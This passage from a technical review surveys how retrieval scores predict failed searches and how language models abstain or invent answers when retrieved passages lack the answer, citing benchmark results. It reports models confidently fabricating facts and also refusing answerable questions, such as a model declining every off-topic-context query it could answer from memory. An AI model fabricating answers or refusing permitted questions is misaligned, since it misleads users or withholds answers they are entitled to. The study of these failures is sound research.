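| Spread | σ, the standard deviation of the scores | 0.102 | 0.010 |
| NQC, normalized query commitment | σ divided by the mean score | 0.157 | 0.012 |
| LSMV, linearized score magnitude and variance | s₁ × σ | 0.087 | 0.009 |

A threshold on the top score does not distinguish between the lists, but every other measure is about ten times larger for the first. Another classical measure, weighted information gain (WIG), scores the whole collection as if it were one long document. It averages how far the top scores exceed that collection score, then divides by the square root of the number of words in the question. The original NQC divides by the same collection score. Embedding search has no standard equivalent of that score, so the version of NQC in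 the table uses the mean of the returned scores instead.

The gap and the spread are likely to work better than the top score because they don't change when all the scores for one question shift by the same constant. Contrastive training doesn't determine that constant.

Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *The Magnitude Mirage*, criticize the common practice of dropping every passage below a fixed similarity, an option in the toolkits LangChain and LlamaIndex. They compared the top score with five measures of shape on 11 retrievers and 28 datasets, and counted a search as successful if the top 25 results included at least one relevant document. Four datasets required ordinary matching by meaning, twelve required logical reasoning, and twelve had conditions about time.

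On the ordinary datasets, the top score had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.75. Using the gap or LSMV instead raised the AUROC for every embedding model, by up to 0.16. On the logical datasets, the top score was nearly useless, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.61, while the measures of shape brought the general-purpose embedding models to between 0.59 and 0.65. Replacing the top score mattered far more than which measure replaced it. For keyword search, however, the gap hardly improved on BM25's top score on the ordinary or logical datasets.

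A detector with an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.65 is better than chance but still weak. By the conversion above, that range corresponds to a recall of 9 to 14% at a 5% false positive rate.

Holdcroft and colleagues also tested the effect on answers. They gave the language model Qwen3.6-27B the top five documents for each of 1,384 questions from the logical datasets, and GPT-4o graded its answers. Averaged over the 11 retrievers, 63.5% were correct. Accuracy was 65.8% among the tenth of questions with the highest top scores and 74.1% among the tenth with the largest gaps. When the system answered only the half with the larger gaps, accuracy rose to 68.8%. The model would therefore have answered about 58% of the other half correctly, so refusing those questions to gain five points of accuracy would have withheld more correct answers than wrong ones.

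Every question in these datasets has at least one relevant document in the collection, so the experiments measure how well scores predict search misses. Scores may look different when the collection has no relevant document. If the *Minecraft* wiki has nothing on copper horse armor, the pages on the other materials get similar scores, and a gap threshold would correctly trigger a refusal. But pages also get similar scores when dozens of them repeat the same fact. Refusing would then be a mistake, because the small gap reflects plentiful evidence.

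Couzon reached similar numbers with the stricter label on three datasets where retrieval fails in different ways. The variance of the cosine similarities had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.77 on all three. The overlap between different retrievers' results was useful on a medical dataset full of jargon (0.73 to 0.76), presumably because different models make different errors on unfamiliar words. It fell to near chance on questions that need several linked facts, because the first search finds a convincing passage about the first fact and the scores don't show that a second one is missing.

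### Combining signals and testing the cut again

For such questions, Bacellar (2026), in *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval*, combines nine numbers in a logistic function to estimate the probability that the search has found every necessary passage. Eight describe the scores of a first search and a follow-up search, such as the top score, the gap to the second result and the ratio of the top score to the average of the top 50. The ninth is the number of words in the question. When there are no follow-up scores, the method uses the remaining six numbers.

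Bacellar ranked the questions by this probability, computed the share of successful searches among the highest-ranked questions, and averaged that share over all possible cutoffs. The first two rows of the results come from a system in which a language model helps select the passages, and the other rows come from plain embedding search.

| Dataset | Random order | Top score | Question length alone | Combined signals |
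|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, with language model | 0.576 | 0.751 | 0.751 | 0.790 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, with language model | 0.841 | 0.912 | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| HoVer | 0.661 | 0.839 | 0.742 | 0.873 |
| MuSiQue | 0.366 | 0.510 | 0.426 | 0.556 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.402 | 0.480 | 0.526 | 0.649 |

The combination beat the top score everywhere. In the first row, answering only the better half of the questions cut the share with missing passages from 39.5% to 20.6%. But on MuSiQue with the language model, preferring short questions worked as well as the top score, and on 2WikiMultiHopQA it matched the full combination, without using the search results at all. Long questions in these datasets tend to need more linked facts. Bacellar also reports that a model trained on MuSiQue works almost as well on 2WikiMultiHopQA, at 0.942, and takes this as evidence that the signals generalize. Question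 length alone does slightly better there with no training, so the transfer may be largely due to this pattern in the benchmark questions. A deployed system can't rely on the pattern, because a short question about copper horse armor is no more answerable than a long one.

Bacellar's work on thresholds is more generally useful. It limits a different rate, the share of answered questions for which the search failed, which was 13.6% in the worked example above. Organizations often want to limit this rate, but it is harder to control than false refusals because it depends on how common failed searches are. The simplest rule picks the lowest threshold that meets the target on the calibration questions. Bacellar randomly split 1,000 MuSiQue questions in half 2,000 times, each time choosing the threshold on one half and measuring the result on the other.

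The simple rule missed its target in 56 to 67% of the splits, depending on how strict the target was. A safer rule, which Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed in 2017, accepts a cut only if a statistical upper bound on the failure rate, not just the observed rate, is within the target. This rule missed in 4 to 7% of the splits, but the system answered far fewer questions. For a target of 30% failures, the system answered 64% of the questions instead of 80%. For a target of 20%, it answered 9% on average, because in most splits no cut qualified and the system refused every question. About 500 labeled questions were too few to certify a strict target with signals this weak.

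### What the label measures

Holdcroft and colleagues, Couzon and Bacellar all counted a search as successful if it found passages that the benchmark marks as relevant. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) tested how much that choice matters by comparing these labels with a language model's judgments on questions from conversations. The model, phi-4, read the returned passages and judged whether they were enough to answer the question. The two methods can disagree because benchmarks mark only some of the passages that contain an answer.

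Under the first label, retrieval scores were the best detector for every retriever. In one test with BM25, the top retrieval score had an AUROC of 0.73, while the best of the language models that read the passages reached 0.63. Under the second label, the order reversed. In the same test, Qwen3-4B, a small model that estimates from the passages whether the question is answerable, reached 0.74, while the top retrieval score, adjusted for differences between subject areas, reached about 0.57.

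The reversal makes sense because a retriever's score is evidence about whether the search went well, which is what the first label records. A threshold tuned against marked passages can therefore seem much better at detecting whether the answer is there than it really is. So someone has to read the passages returned for the calibration sample. Checking whether a known source document appears among them is faster, but it only measures whether the retriever found that document, and another passage may also contain the answer.

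## Experiments that remove the answer: what models do

Retrieval scores can only predict that the returned passages lack the answer. To find out what the generator does when the answer is missing, researchers ask it questions and deliberately keep the answers out of the passages it receives.

From 2001, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of search evaluations, included questions that had no answer in its document collection. SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang published in 2018, involves no search. It gives a model a single passage and checks whether the model abstains when the passage lacks the answer. In 2023, the benchmark RGB applied the same test to retrieval-augmented generation and called it "negative rejection". Researchers still use SQuAD 2.0. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno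 and colleagues, 2026) takes 1,420 questions on aeronautics and space from it, 24.6% of them unanswerable.

### Retrieval and abstention in the models of 2024

Joren and colleagues compared how often models abstain with and without retrieved passages. They used 452 questions from FreshQA, where many answers change over time, and 500 each from MuSiQue and HotpotQA, where many questions need several linked facts. A language model labeled every response as correct, wrong or an abstention.

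All three leading models abstained less often when they had passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. The rate fell from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any passages makes a model more confident.

These figures alone don't establish that, because they cover all questions, including those that retrieval made answerable. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, where the passages were sufficient for 77.4% of the questions. A model that abstained on exactly the rest would have an abstention rate of 22.6%. If Gemini's 18.6% comes from the same dataset, most of the fall in abstention was an improvement.

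More worryingly, *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, by two of the paper's coauthors (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), reports that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without passages and 66.1% with insufficient ones. The paper tested Gemma 2 27B. Neither text names the dataset behind the two percentages, but it can't be HotpotQA, because the paper reports that Gemma answered 37.9% of the HotpotQA questions with insufficient passages correctly, which leaves at most 62.1% wrong.

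The two percentages also cover different sets of questions. The paper reports the rate without passages for the whole dataset, but the rate with insufficient passages only for questions where retrieval didn't return enough information. Those questions may be harder in general, so the passages may not have caused all of the rise.

The instructions may have contributed too. The prompt for the main experiments told the model to use only the search results and to end with "The answer is:", but didn't offer "I don't know" as an option. A smaller model, Mistral 7B, had that option both with and without passages, and its results are less alarming.

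| Mistral 7B | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, no passages | 6.6% | 29.8% | 63.6% |
| MuSiQue, with passages | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| HotpotQA, no passages | 32.0% | 7.6% | 60.4% |
| HotpotQA, with passages | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |

On MuSiQue, abstention fell and the share of correct answers rose by a larger amount. Abstention rose slightly on the other dataset, and wrong answers fell on both. These rows again mix sufficient and insufficient passages, so they don't show what Mistral did when the answer was missing.

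The best evidence in Joren and colleagues' paper is a set of 115 questions whose passages people labeled by hand. They made the set difficult by including closely related text that lacked the answer. On the 52 questions with insufficient passages, the five models abstained 50 to 73% of the time and answered wrongly 15 to 40%. GPT-4o had the lowest rate of wrong answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro the highest. On the 63 questions with sufficient passages, the models still abstained 2 to 11% of the time. With so few questions, a single response changes these rates by about two percentage points.

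Only 8 to 23% of the responses to the 52 questions were correct, compared with the 35 to 62% that leading models reached on the three larger datasets. Memory, lucky guesses and partial information explain much of that higher range, and Joren and colleagues describe several other routes to a correct answer:

- Some questions are ambiguous, and the model happens to pick the intended meaning. One asked for the spouse of a cast member of a film without saying which cast member.
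- In one case, the model had to cross-reference long lists of cycling events and winners, which the automatic rater judged insufficient.
- The rater or the grader sometimes made a mistake.

A correct answer from insufficient passages is therefore weak evidence of whether the model detected the gap. The percentages all describe models from 2024, which newer ones have since replaced.

### A test built from pages that came later

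The questions in those datasets all have answers, so a model may know an answer even when the passages lack it. Thakur and colleagues designed DECLINECRAFT so that neither the collection nor the model's training data would contain the answer. The retriever searches a frozen copy of the *Minecraft* wiki, and the 300 unanswerable questions ask about 170 pages that editors created after the freeze, between 2 April 2025 and 6 September 2026. Another 700 questions have answers in the frozen copy.

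A language model writes both kinds of question in the same way:

1. It reads three random passages from the old collection and writes a short scenario, such as riding a horse across the plains.
2. An embedding search finds passages that resemble the scenario. It searches the old collection for an answerable question and the later pages for an unanswerable one.
3. The pipeline picks one of the five best eligible passages at random, and the model lists facts that this passage adds to older or already used text.
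4. The model writes a question about one of those facts and appends it to the scenario.

The scenarios make the test harder because they steer the search toward the passages they are based on. For 71.3% of the unanswerable questions, the five returned passages included at least one of the scenario's three source passages. When Thakur and colleagues removed the scenarios for ten models, average abstention on the unanswerable questions rose from 50.9% to 57.4%. A test with bare questions would therefore overstate how often models abstain when users describe their situation first.

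A second language model checked every question against the old collection and rejected any that were meant to be unanswerable but that the collection could answer. The researchers then reviewed all the unanswerable questions by hand and replaced 21 that were malformed, such as one about a creeper with a diamond sword. They also excluded wording such as "new" or "recently", which would have revealed that the item might postdate the model's training. With item names removed, a simple classifier could barely tell answerable from unanswerable questions by their phrasing (AUROC 0.57).

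A model might still have read the later pages during training. To check, Thakur and colleagues asked the models the unanswerable questions without retrieval and graded the answers against the later pages. GPT-OSS 120B scored highest, at 19.8%. Its training data ends in June 2024, before any of those pages existed, so its correct answers must be guesses based on older rules of the game. Since no other model scored higher, the check gives no sign that any had learned the new material.

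The same result shows that a model can make a good guess at some of the unanswerable questions. For example, a player might ask whether a new copper tool accepts an enchantment that iron tools already accept. The researchers kept such questions and count even a correct guess as a failure, because neither the old wiki nor the model's training establishes that the old rule applies to the new item. This standard is strict, and some users would prefer a clearly labeled guess.

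### One search raises abstention

Thirteen of the 27 models can answer with or without step-by-step reasoning, which Thakur and colleagues call thinking. Testing those 13 both ways gives 40 configurations. The main measure is the correct abstention rate, the share of unanswerable questions to which the model responds that it lacks the answer. A response doesn't count if it denies the question's premise or adds a guess. A language model labeled the responses, and on a sample of 70 it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 96% of the time.

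The table gives averages over the 40 configurations. In the iterative version, the model judges after each search whether the passages are sufficient and can trigger up to two more rounds.

| | No retrieval | One search | Iterative search |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unanswerable questions** | | | |
| Abstained | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Denied the premise | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Answered anyway | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
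| **Answerable questions** | | | |
| Attempted an answer | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

A single search significantly raised correct abstention in 38 of the 40 configurations and significantly lowered it in none. The models also attempted more of the answerable questions, so they did not become more likely to abstain in general.

A likely reason is that the passages help the model detect missing information. Without them, a question about copper horse armor looks like any other question about the game. When the passages list the armor points for four other materials, the model can detect that copper is missing. The prompts may also have contributed. With retrieval, the model could refuse by stating that the provided context does not contain the answer, whereas without retrieval it had to state that it did not know. Models may produce the first statement more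 readily, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the passages.

The averages hide very large differences between models. In this selection, the first two models ran without step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Abstained, no retrieval | Abstained, one search | Abstained, iterative search | Answerable questions attempted, one search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% | 87.7% | 84.0% | 78.7% |
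| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0% | 83.3% | 76.0% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.0% | 70.3% | 52.7% | 97.6% |
| OLMo 3 32B Think | 9.3% | 56.3% | 24.7% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.0% | 33.0% | 24.7% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B-A3B | 8.7% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 99.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest correct abstention rate, but it also refused more than a fifth of the answerable questions. Models tuned to abstain made the same trade-off, and some refused far more of the answerable questions. Gemma 4 31B came close to Gemini's rate while refusing only 4.3% of the answerable questions, so high abstention doesn't require so many false refusals. Gemma's abstention rate without retrieval was only 6%, so a test without passages would have predicted its behavior badly.

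### More searching lowers it again

Iterative search, in which the system searches again when the first passages seem insufficient, made responses to the unanswerable questions worse. Correct abstention fell significantly in 30 of the 40 configurations and rose significantly in none, while accuracy on the answerable questions improved by less than one percentage point.

One question concerned the archetypes of the Sulfur Cube, a creature that the developers added after the collection was frozen. It has twelve. Without retrieval, GPT-OSS 120B invented three. After one search, it abstained. Further searches returned a plausible substitute, a passage about an older creature called the Magma Cube, and the model answered that the Magma Cube was "sometimes called a 'Sulfur Cube'" and came in three sizes.

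Part of the decline may come from reading more text. In a comparison of 11 models, correct abstention was 56.8% with five passages, 51.7% with ten passages from one search and 44.9% with iterative search. But iterative search also changes the queries and adds a step in which the model judges the passages. The prompt for that step has the model decide whether the context is sufficient and what to search for next, but not whether the system should give up. Thakur and colleagues therefore don't attribute the decline to any one of these changes.

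Using fewer passages also has a drawback, because models answer fewer of the answerable questions correctly. Eight models were tested with different numbers of passages from a single search. When the number rose from one to ten, their average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 54.7% to 72.2%, but the average share of unanswerable questions on which they correctly abstained fell from 58.5% to 49.9%. Five passages were enough for most of the accuracy gain.

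The kind of search mattered in a similar way. These averages cover 12 models, each with five passages from one search.

| Search | Correct abstention | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords only | 59.4% | 65.7% |
| Embeddings only | 52.2% | 70.6% |
| Both, merged by rank | 54.7% | 70.1% |
| Merged, with a reranker | 52.5% | 71.5% |
| Merged, with rewritten queries | 52.5% | 69.4% |
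| Merged, with both additions | 49.8% | 71.4% |

Keyword search led to the most abstention and the lowest accuracy. Adding both a reranker and rewritten queries lowered correct abstention for all 12 models. This may be because a search that is better at finding related passages also finds better substitutes when the right passage doesn't exist. However, the evidence for individual models is thin, since only three of the 60 comparisons between the merged search and an alternative were statistically significant.

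Most tests use only answerable questions. On these tests, a developer who adds a reranker will see a small gain but won't see that the system has become more likely to answer when it should abstain.

### Reasoning, size and release date

Without retrieval, step-by-step reasoning lowered correct abstention by an average of 14 points across the 13 models that Thakur and colleagues could test with and without such reasoning. The drop was significant for eight models, and no model improved significantly.

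Of the abstentions lost with reasoning, 54.6% became premise denials and the rest became attempted answers. In 3,404 matched pairs of responses to the same question, reasoning turned 372 abstentions into premise denials and only 51 premise denials into abstentions. A model that reasons about an unfamiliar item seems more likely to conclude that the item doesn't exist.

With one search, turning reasoning on had almost no average effect (−0.9 points) because it helped some models and hurt others. Six Qwen3 models gained 11.6 points on average, and the other seven models lost 11.6. Qwen3 8B rose from 35.0% to 63.4%, while Gemma 4 31B fell from 83.3% to 65.0%.

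Model size didn't predict correct abstention either. Among the 20 models with openly available weights, larger ones answered more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.60 between total size and accuracy (0 means no relation and 1 means identical order). The correlation between total size and correct abstention was −0.24, which could easily be due to chance. With only 20 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.45 in either direction to be significant, so the test could have missed a moderate relation. The correlation between release date and correct abstention was −0.16 across all 27 models.

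The conclusion about release date depends on how one scores premise denials, in which the model asserts that the item doesn't exist. A more lenient rule would count these as successes, since the model didn't invent a number of armor points. Under that rule, newer models do better, with a significant correlation of 0.47. They decline to answer more often, but frequently by denying the premise. The Qwen3.5 models admitted missing knowledge on 35.1% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 69.7% for Command A, but under the lenient rule they score 73.9% and Command A scores 72.0%. Reasoning without retrieval also no longer lowers the average under that rule.

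The strict rule is better when other programs act on the system's claims, because those programs cannot distinguish a false denial from a correct one. Telling the models in the prompt that the game could contain items newer than their training data might prevent many of these denials, but Thakur and colleagues did not try this.

The experiment is also limited to one wiki, one way of splitting the pages and one embedding model. The closed models were mostly small or inexpensive versions, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, so the results don't show how the largest commercial models behave. Language models wrote, checked and graded nearly everything, although the human annotators agreed with the grader at least as well as they agreed with one another.

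### Why studies disagree about retrieval

Joren and colleagues found that retrieval lowers abstention, while Thakur and colleagues found that retrieval raises it. The results look contradictory because the two studies measured different things.

The two studies differ most in their questions. Joren and colleagues counted abstentions over questions that all have answers, and retrieval often supplied those answers. Thakur and colleagues counted only questions that neither the wiki nor the model could answer. On their answerable questions, abstention also fell with retrieval, from 9.4% to 2.7%. If fewer than about 15% of their questions had been unanswerable, the same responses would have given a lower overall abstention rate with retrieval than without it.

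The abstention rates without retrieval also differed widely. FreshQA questions are clearly about facts that change, so a model without search has good reason to decline them. Gemini declined all of them, so its abstention rate could only fall. The *Minecraft* questions contain no hint that the item is recent. Models without retrieval usually denied that the item existed or answered confidently, so their abstention rate could rise considerably.

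Scoring explains a smaller part. The grader in the first study counted "invalid question" responses as abstentions, and these may include some premise denials. If premise denials count as abstentions in the *Minecraft* results, the abstention rate rises from 49.5% to 70.2% instead of from 17.1% to 56.4%. The effect of retrieval is then about half as large but in the same direction.

The instructions also differed. In the first study, the main prompt required an answer from the search results and did not mention abstention. The *Minecraft* prompt gave the model an exact sentence for refusing and allowed it to use its own knowledge. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) shows how strongly a model can follow a rule for refusing. The experiment is mainly about tampering with retrieved passages, but one condition uses three true passages on unrelated topics. The prompt told a compressed version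 of Llama 3.1 8B to answer only from the context and otherwise to reply "Not enough information".

| Condition | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| No passages, told to use its own knowledge | 83.7% | 0% |
| Off-topic passages, told to use only the context | 0% | 100% |

The model abstained in all 147 runs with off-topic passages, although it could answer most of the questions from memory. It even did slightly worse with relevant passages than with none. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" without passages, but with the retrieved passages it replied that it had too little information.

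The model behaved perfectly in the off-topic condition by the grounding standard, but if it may answer from memory, most of those refusals withheld a correct answer. The experiment is also easier than a typical empty retrieval, because passages on another subject contain no plausible wrong answer. It used only 37 different questions about well-known facts, each in several runs, and even a perfect record on that many questions is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 8%.

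The context-only rule also works with passages that are close to the subject. In the single-passage test on *Minecraft* questions, the strict prompt, taken from RefusalBench, made models decline nearly all the unanswerable questions but also many answerable ones. RefusalBench (Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) alters pairs of questions and passages to test whether a model declines when the passage no longer supports an answer. A high score on such a test shows that a model can follow the rule, but not that it can tell which questions it can answer with or without the passage.

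### Questions that are partly answerable

Most of these tests ask for one missing fact. UAEval4RAG (Peng and colleagues, 2025) generates such questions for any collection from recent news that the collection lacks. It also includes other kinds of unanswerable request, and judges whether the system's response is acceptable. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) object that the questions are simple and that models can answer some of them from training.

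Liu and colleagues made harder questions by combining two to six passages, at least one of which comes from a recent article outside the collection, such as a news story or a scientific preprint. If all the passages come from outside, the question is fully unanswerable. If some come from the collection, the system can find part of the answer but lacks at least one necessary fact. They generated 3,048 such questions for two large document collections.

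Systems built on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fewer acceptable responses to these questions than to those from UAEval4RAG. The share of acceptable responses also fell as the number of linked facts rose. Tests with a single missing fact may therefore overstate how well a system handles the longer questions that people ask in research or at work.

Another problem with earlier multi-step questions is that models can often answer them by a shortcut, without connecting the facts. Liu and colleagues estimated that shortcuts could account for up to 96.7% of the performance on an earlier benchmark, MultiHop-RAG, compared with at most 23.6% on their own questions. Shortcuts also affect abstention, because a model that can answer without a fact does not have to detect that the fact is missing.

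Their questions are less certain to be unanswerable than the *Minecraft* ones, because a language model checked only the ten best passages from a search of the collection and could have missed an answer elsewhere in it. The same model, Llama 3.3 70B, also wrote the questions, although the researchers reviewed some examples by hand.

Partial answers are still closer to what many users need. Thakur and colleagues give the example of a player who asks whether copper horse armor would let a horse survive three arrows. The old wiki covers arrow damage and horse health, so a useful response would report both and say that only the protection from copper armor is missing.

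## Why models fill the gap: evidence from inside the model and from training

When a model invents an armor value for copper, either it failed to detect that the passages lack the value, or it detected the gap and answered anyway. The response looks the same in both cases, but the first requires making the model better at recognizing when passages lack an answer, and the second requires changing the rule it uses to decide when to answer. Researchers have looked for evidence in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) and in experiments that train models to abstain and measure what else changes.

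### A direction for missing answers

In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) compared activations for questions whose passage contained the answer and questions whose passage didn't. They used two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and four datasets with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. They prompted the models to respond "unanswerable" when the passage lacked the answer.

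A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector of activations for every token (a word or part of a word). Lavi and colleagues took the vectors at the last few tokens before the response begins, when the model has processed the whole passage and question. The method has three steps:

1. For each layer and token position, they subtracted the average vector for answerable questions from the average vector for unanswerable ones. Each difference is a candidate direction.
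2. On separate questions, they added each candidate to the activations and measured how likely the response then was to start with "un", the first token of "unanswerable". They kept the candidate with the strongest effect, which consistently came from a layer near the middle.
3. A new question's score is h · v/‖v‖, where h is its activation vector and v is the chosen direction. If the score exceeds a threshold, the question counts as unanswerable.

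Averaged over the four datasets, the direction caught 83.6% of the unanswerable questions for Llama and 81.9% for Gemma. The models declined to answer fewer of them, even when the prompt invited them to abstain. The direction also did better on F1, which penalizes both false alarms and misses. The activations therefore contained information about the gap that the responses did not fully reflect, which suggests that models sometimes detect a gap and answer anyway.

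Lavi and colleagues then tested whether the direction affects the models' behavior. With a strong push along it, the models abstained on 96.8% of the unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of the answerable ones. With an equally strong push the other way, they abstained on 19.4% of the unanswerable questions and 2.0% of the answerable ones. The direction controls whether the models abstain, but pushing along it doesn't help them abstain on the right questions.

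This result is also partly built into the method, because step 2 selects the direction that most often produces the word "unanswerable". The direction may represent a decision to decline more than recognition that information is missing. It transferred only weakly to questions containing a false assumption, where F1 stayed between 59% and 62% even with a new threshold.

### Why the threshold moves between datasets

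Like a similarity score, this score has no natural zero point. Unanswerable questions tended to score higher than answerable ones in every dataset, but the best threshold differed between datasets. When Lavi and colleagues applied the same direction to a new dataset and reset only the threshold, using labeled examples from that dataset, performance came within 2.6% on average of a direction derived from the new dataset itself.

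Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, found a more extreme case. They wrote short factual scenarios and added either a sentence with the answer or an irrelevant one. Within a scenario, their readout, a simple classifier of the model's activations, almost always ranked the version with the answer higher. But when they applied the threshold from the training scenarios to new ones, balanced accuracy was only 64% for Qwen2.5 7B and 59% for Gemma 2 9B. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on answerable and unanswerable inputs, and chance is 50%. A threshold set on other scenarios raised it to 90% and 92%.

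But a new threshold can't correct a bad ranking, and the ranking depends on the examples used to train the readout. The easiest way to make an unanswerable example is to delete the passage. Zhang and colleagues compared a readout trained on such examples with one trained on examples that keep a related passage lacking the answer, such as one about the Eastern Bloc for a question about the Western Bloc. The questions, labels and answerable examples were the same for both. The researchers then corrected both readouts in the same way, using labeled examples with passages. The table gives their AUROC on new texts.

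| | Trained with passages deleted | Trained with passages kept |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.923 | 0.947 |
| SQuAD 2.0, Gemma 2 9B | 0.904 | 0.934 |
| RepLiQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.984 | 0.996 |
| RepLiQA, Gemma 2 9B | 0.978 | 0.992 |

Keeping the passages also gave better probabilities. On SQuAD 2.0, Gemma's Brier loss (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label, 1 or 0) was 0.099 with the passages kept and 0.121 with them deleted. Qwen's was 0.088 with them kept, compared with 0.106. A readout trained on examples with the passages deleted can succeed in training by detecting that there is no text. That is little help with the copper horse armor question, which comes with five passages about horse armor.

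The advantage depends on the method. With a readout built from the difference between averages, as in the work of Lavi and colleagues, deleting the passages gave slightly better probabilities for Gemma on SQuAD 2.0. The RepLiQA results are also weak evidence about reading, because a classifier given only the word counts of the question and the passage reached a balanced accuracy of 95.3% there, higher than either model's readout. RepLiQA was one of the four datasets Lavi and colleagues used, so part of their success may also come from word counts.

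Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the signal could improve a system's answers. For 11,873 SQuAD 2.0 questions, they used the readout to decide whether to keep the model's answer or replace it with an abstention. Gemma's score rose from 70.7 to 78.9 on a 0-to-100 scale that rewards both correct answers and correct abstentions. Qwen's rose from 81.5 to 82.7, which could be due to chance.

Gemma's improvement did not require access to its activations. A veto based only on the probability the model gave to the prescribed abstention response reached 78.1, which is not clearly different from 78.9. Gemma often assigned a fairly high probability to abstention but a higher one to an answer, so a different cutoff recovered most of the lost performance. For this model and dataset, a good part of the problem was the rule for choosing a response. These results do not show how the model arrives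 at its answer, since a classifier can extract information from activations that the model itself does not use.

### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), researchers at Anthropic proposed a mechanism to explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku answers some questions and declines others. They traced how features, which are patterns of activation with a recognizable meaning, influence one another. In their account, the model declines by default because features that favor a refusal stay active unless features for a familiar person or thing suppress them.

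For example, the model answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, the model responded that Batkin plays chess. A similar error would occur without this intervention if the name were familiar but the model lacked the requested fact. The familiar name would suppress the refusal, and the model would produce an answer anyway.

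This could explain some confident answers about copper horse armor without retrieval, because "copper" and "horse armor" are both familiar even though the combination is new. But the researchers studied only one model and a few prompts, and they asked questions without supplying passages. If retrieved passages mainly made a subject look more familiar, retrieval should lower abstention on unanswerable questions. In the *Minecraft* experiment, a single search instead raised abstention for nearly every configuration. Passages may make a subject more familiar, but they also show what is missing, and the second effect was evidently stronger there.

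### The pull of related passages

Related passages can also mislead a model by offering a plausible wrong answer. *Rethinking Relevance* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024), a summary of their paper *The Power of Noise*, gives the example of a question about the color of Napoleon's horse. A search might return one passage that says the horse was grey and another that says his wife's horse was brown.

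Llama 2 7B answered 56.4% of questions correctly when given only the passage containing the answer. Adding one distracting passage, which the retriever had ranked highly but which did not help answer the question, lowered accuracy to 42.8%. With 18 distracting passages, accuracy was 37.8%, so almost three quarters of the loss came from the first. These prompts all contained the answer. Empty retrieval is a harder case because every candidate answer in the text is wrong.

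The extra length does not fully explain the loss, because unrelated text can help. Adding 15 random Wikipedia passages to four retrieved ones raised accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%. But with a single retrieved passage, adding one to five random ones lowered accuracy from 16.2% to between 13.0% and 14.6%, and accuracy exceeded 16.2% only with eight or more. The researchers used a model from 2023 and measured whether its response contained the right answer, not whether it abstained.

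Newer models show a related pattern for abstention. Thakur and colleagues found that correct abstention declined on average when models received more passages, but the size of the decline varied widely between models. Going from one passage to ten lowered correct abstention from 81.7% to 69.0% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 43.7% to 26.3% for Qwen3.5 27B, but hardly changed it for Qwen3 32B (56.0% and 56.7%). The ten passages were all search results, so this test can't separate the effect of related content from the effect of length.

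### Why guessing pays

Even when a model detects that the answer is missing from its sources, the usual way of grading gives it no reason to abstain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that models invent answers because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. In their account, when a model cannot distinguish false statements from facts, learning to predict text leads it to produce some false ones. Two of the researchers, Kalai and Vempala, had already argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that models that predict text well should do this even under ideal conditions. The later paper adds that the errors persist because developers optimize models to do well on tests, and most tests reward guessing.

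Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with probability p of being right scores p points on average if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so answering is never worse, however small p is.

If a wrong answer instead costs c points, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p)c,

which is positive only when p > c/(1 + c). Setting the penalty to c = t/(1 − t) makes that cutoff exactly t, so answering pays only when the model's chance of being right exceeds t.

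Suppose a model has read the armor points for the other four materials and has a 40% chance of guessing copper's correctly. Without a penalty for wrong answers, the guess is worth 0.4 points on average. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 and the guess is worth 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4, so the model should abstain. For t = 0.25, the penalty is 1/3 and the guess is worth 0.2, so the model should answer.

The choice of penalty can also change which model looks better. The counts below come from applying Thakur and colleagues' single-search rates to their 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions. Gemini ran without step-by-step reasoning. A partly correct answer counts as half correct and half wrong, and premise denials count as errors.

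| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 398 | 510 |
| Wrong | 190 | 388 |
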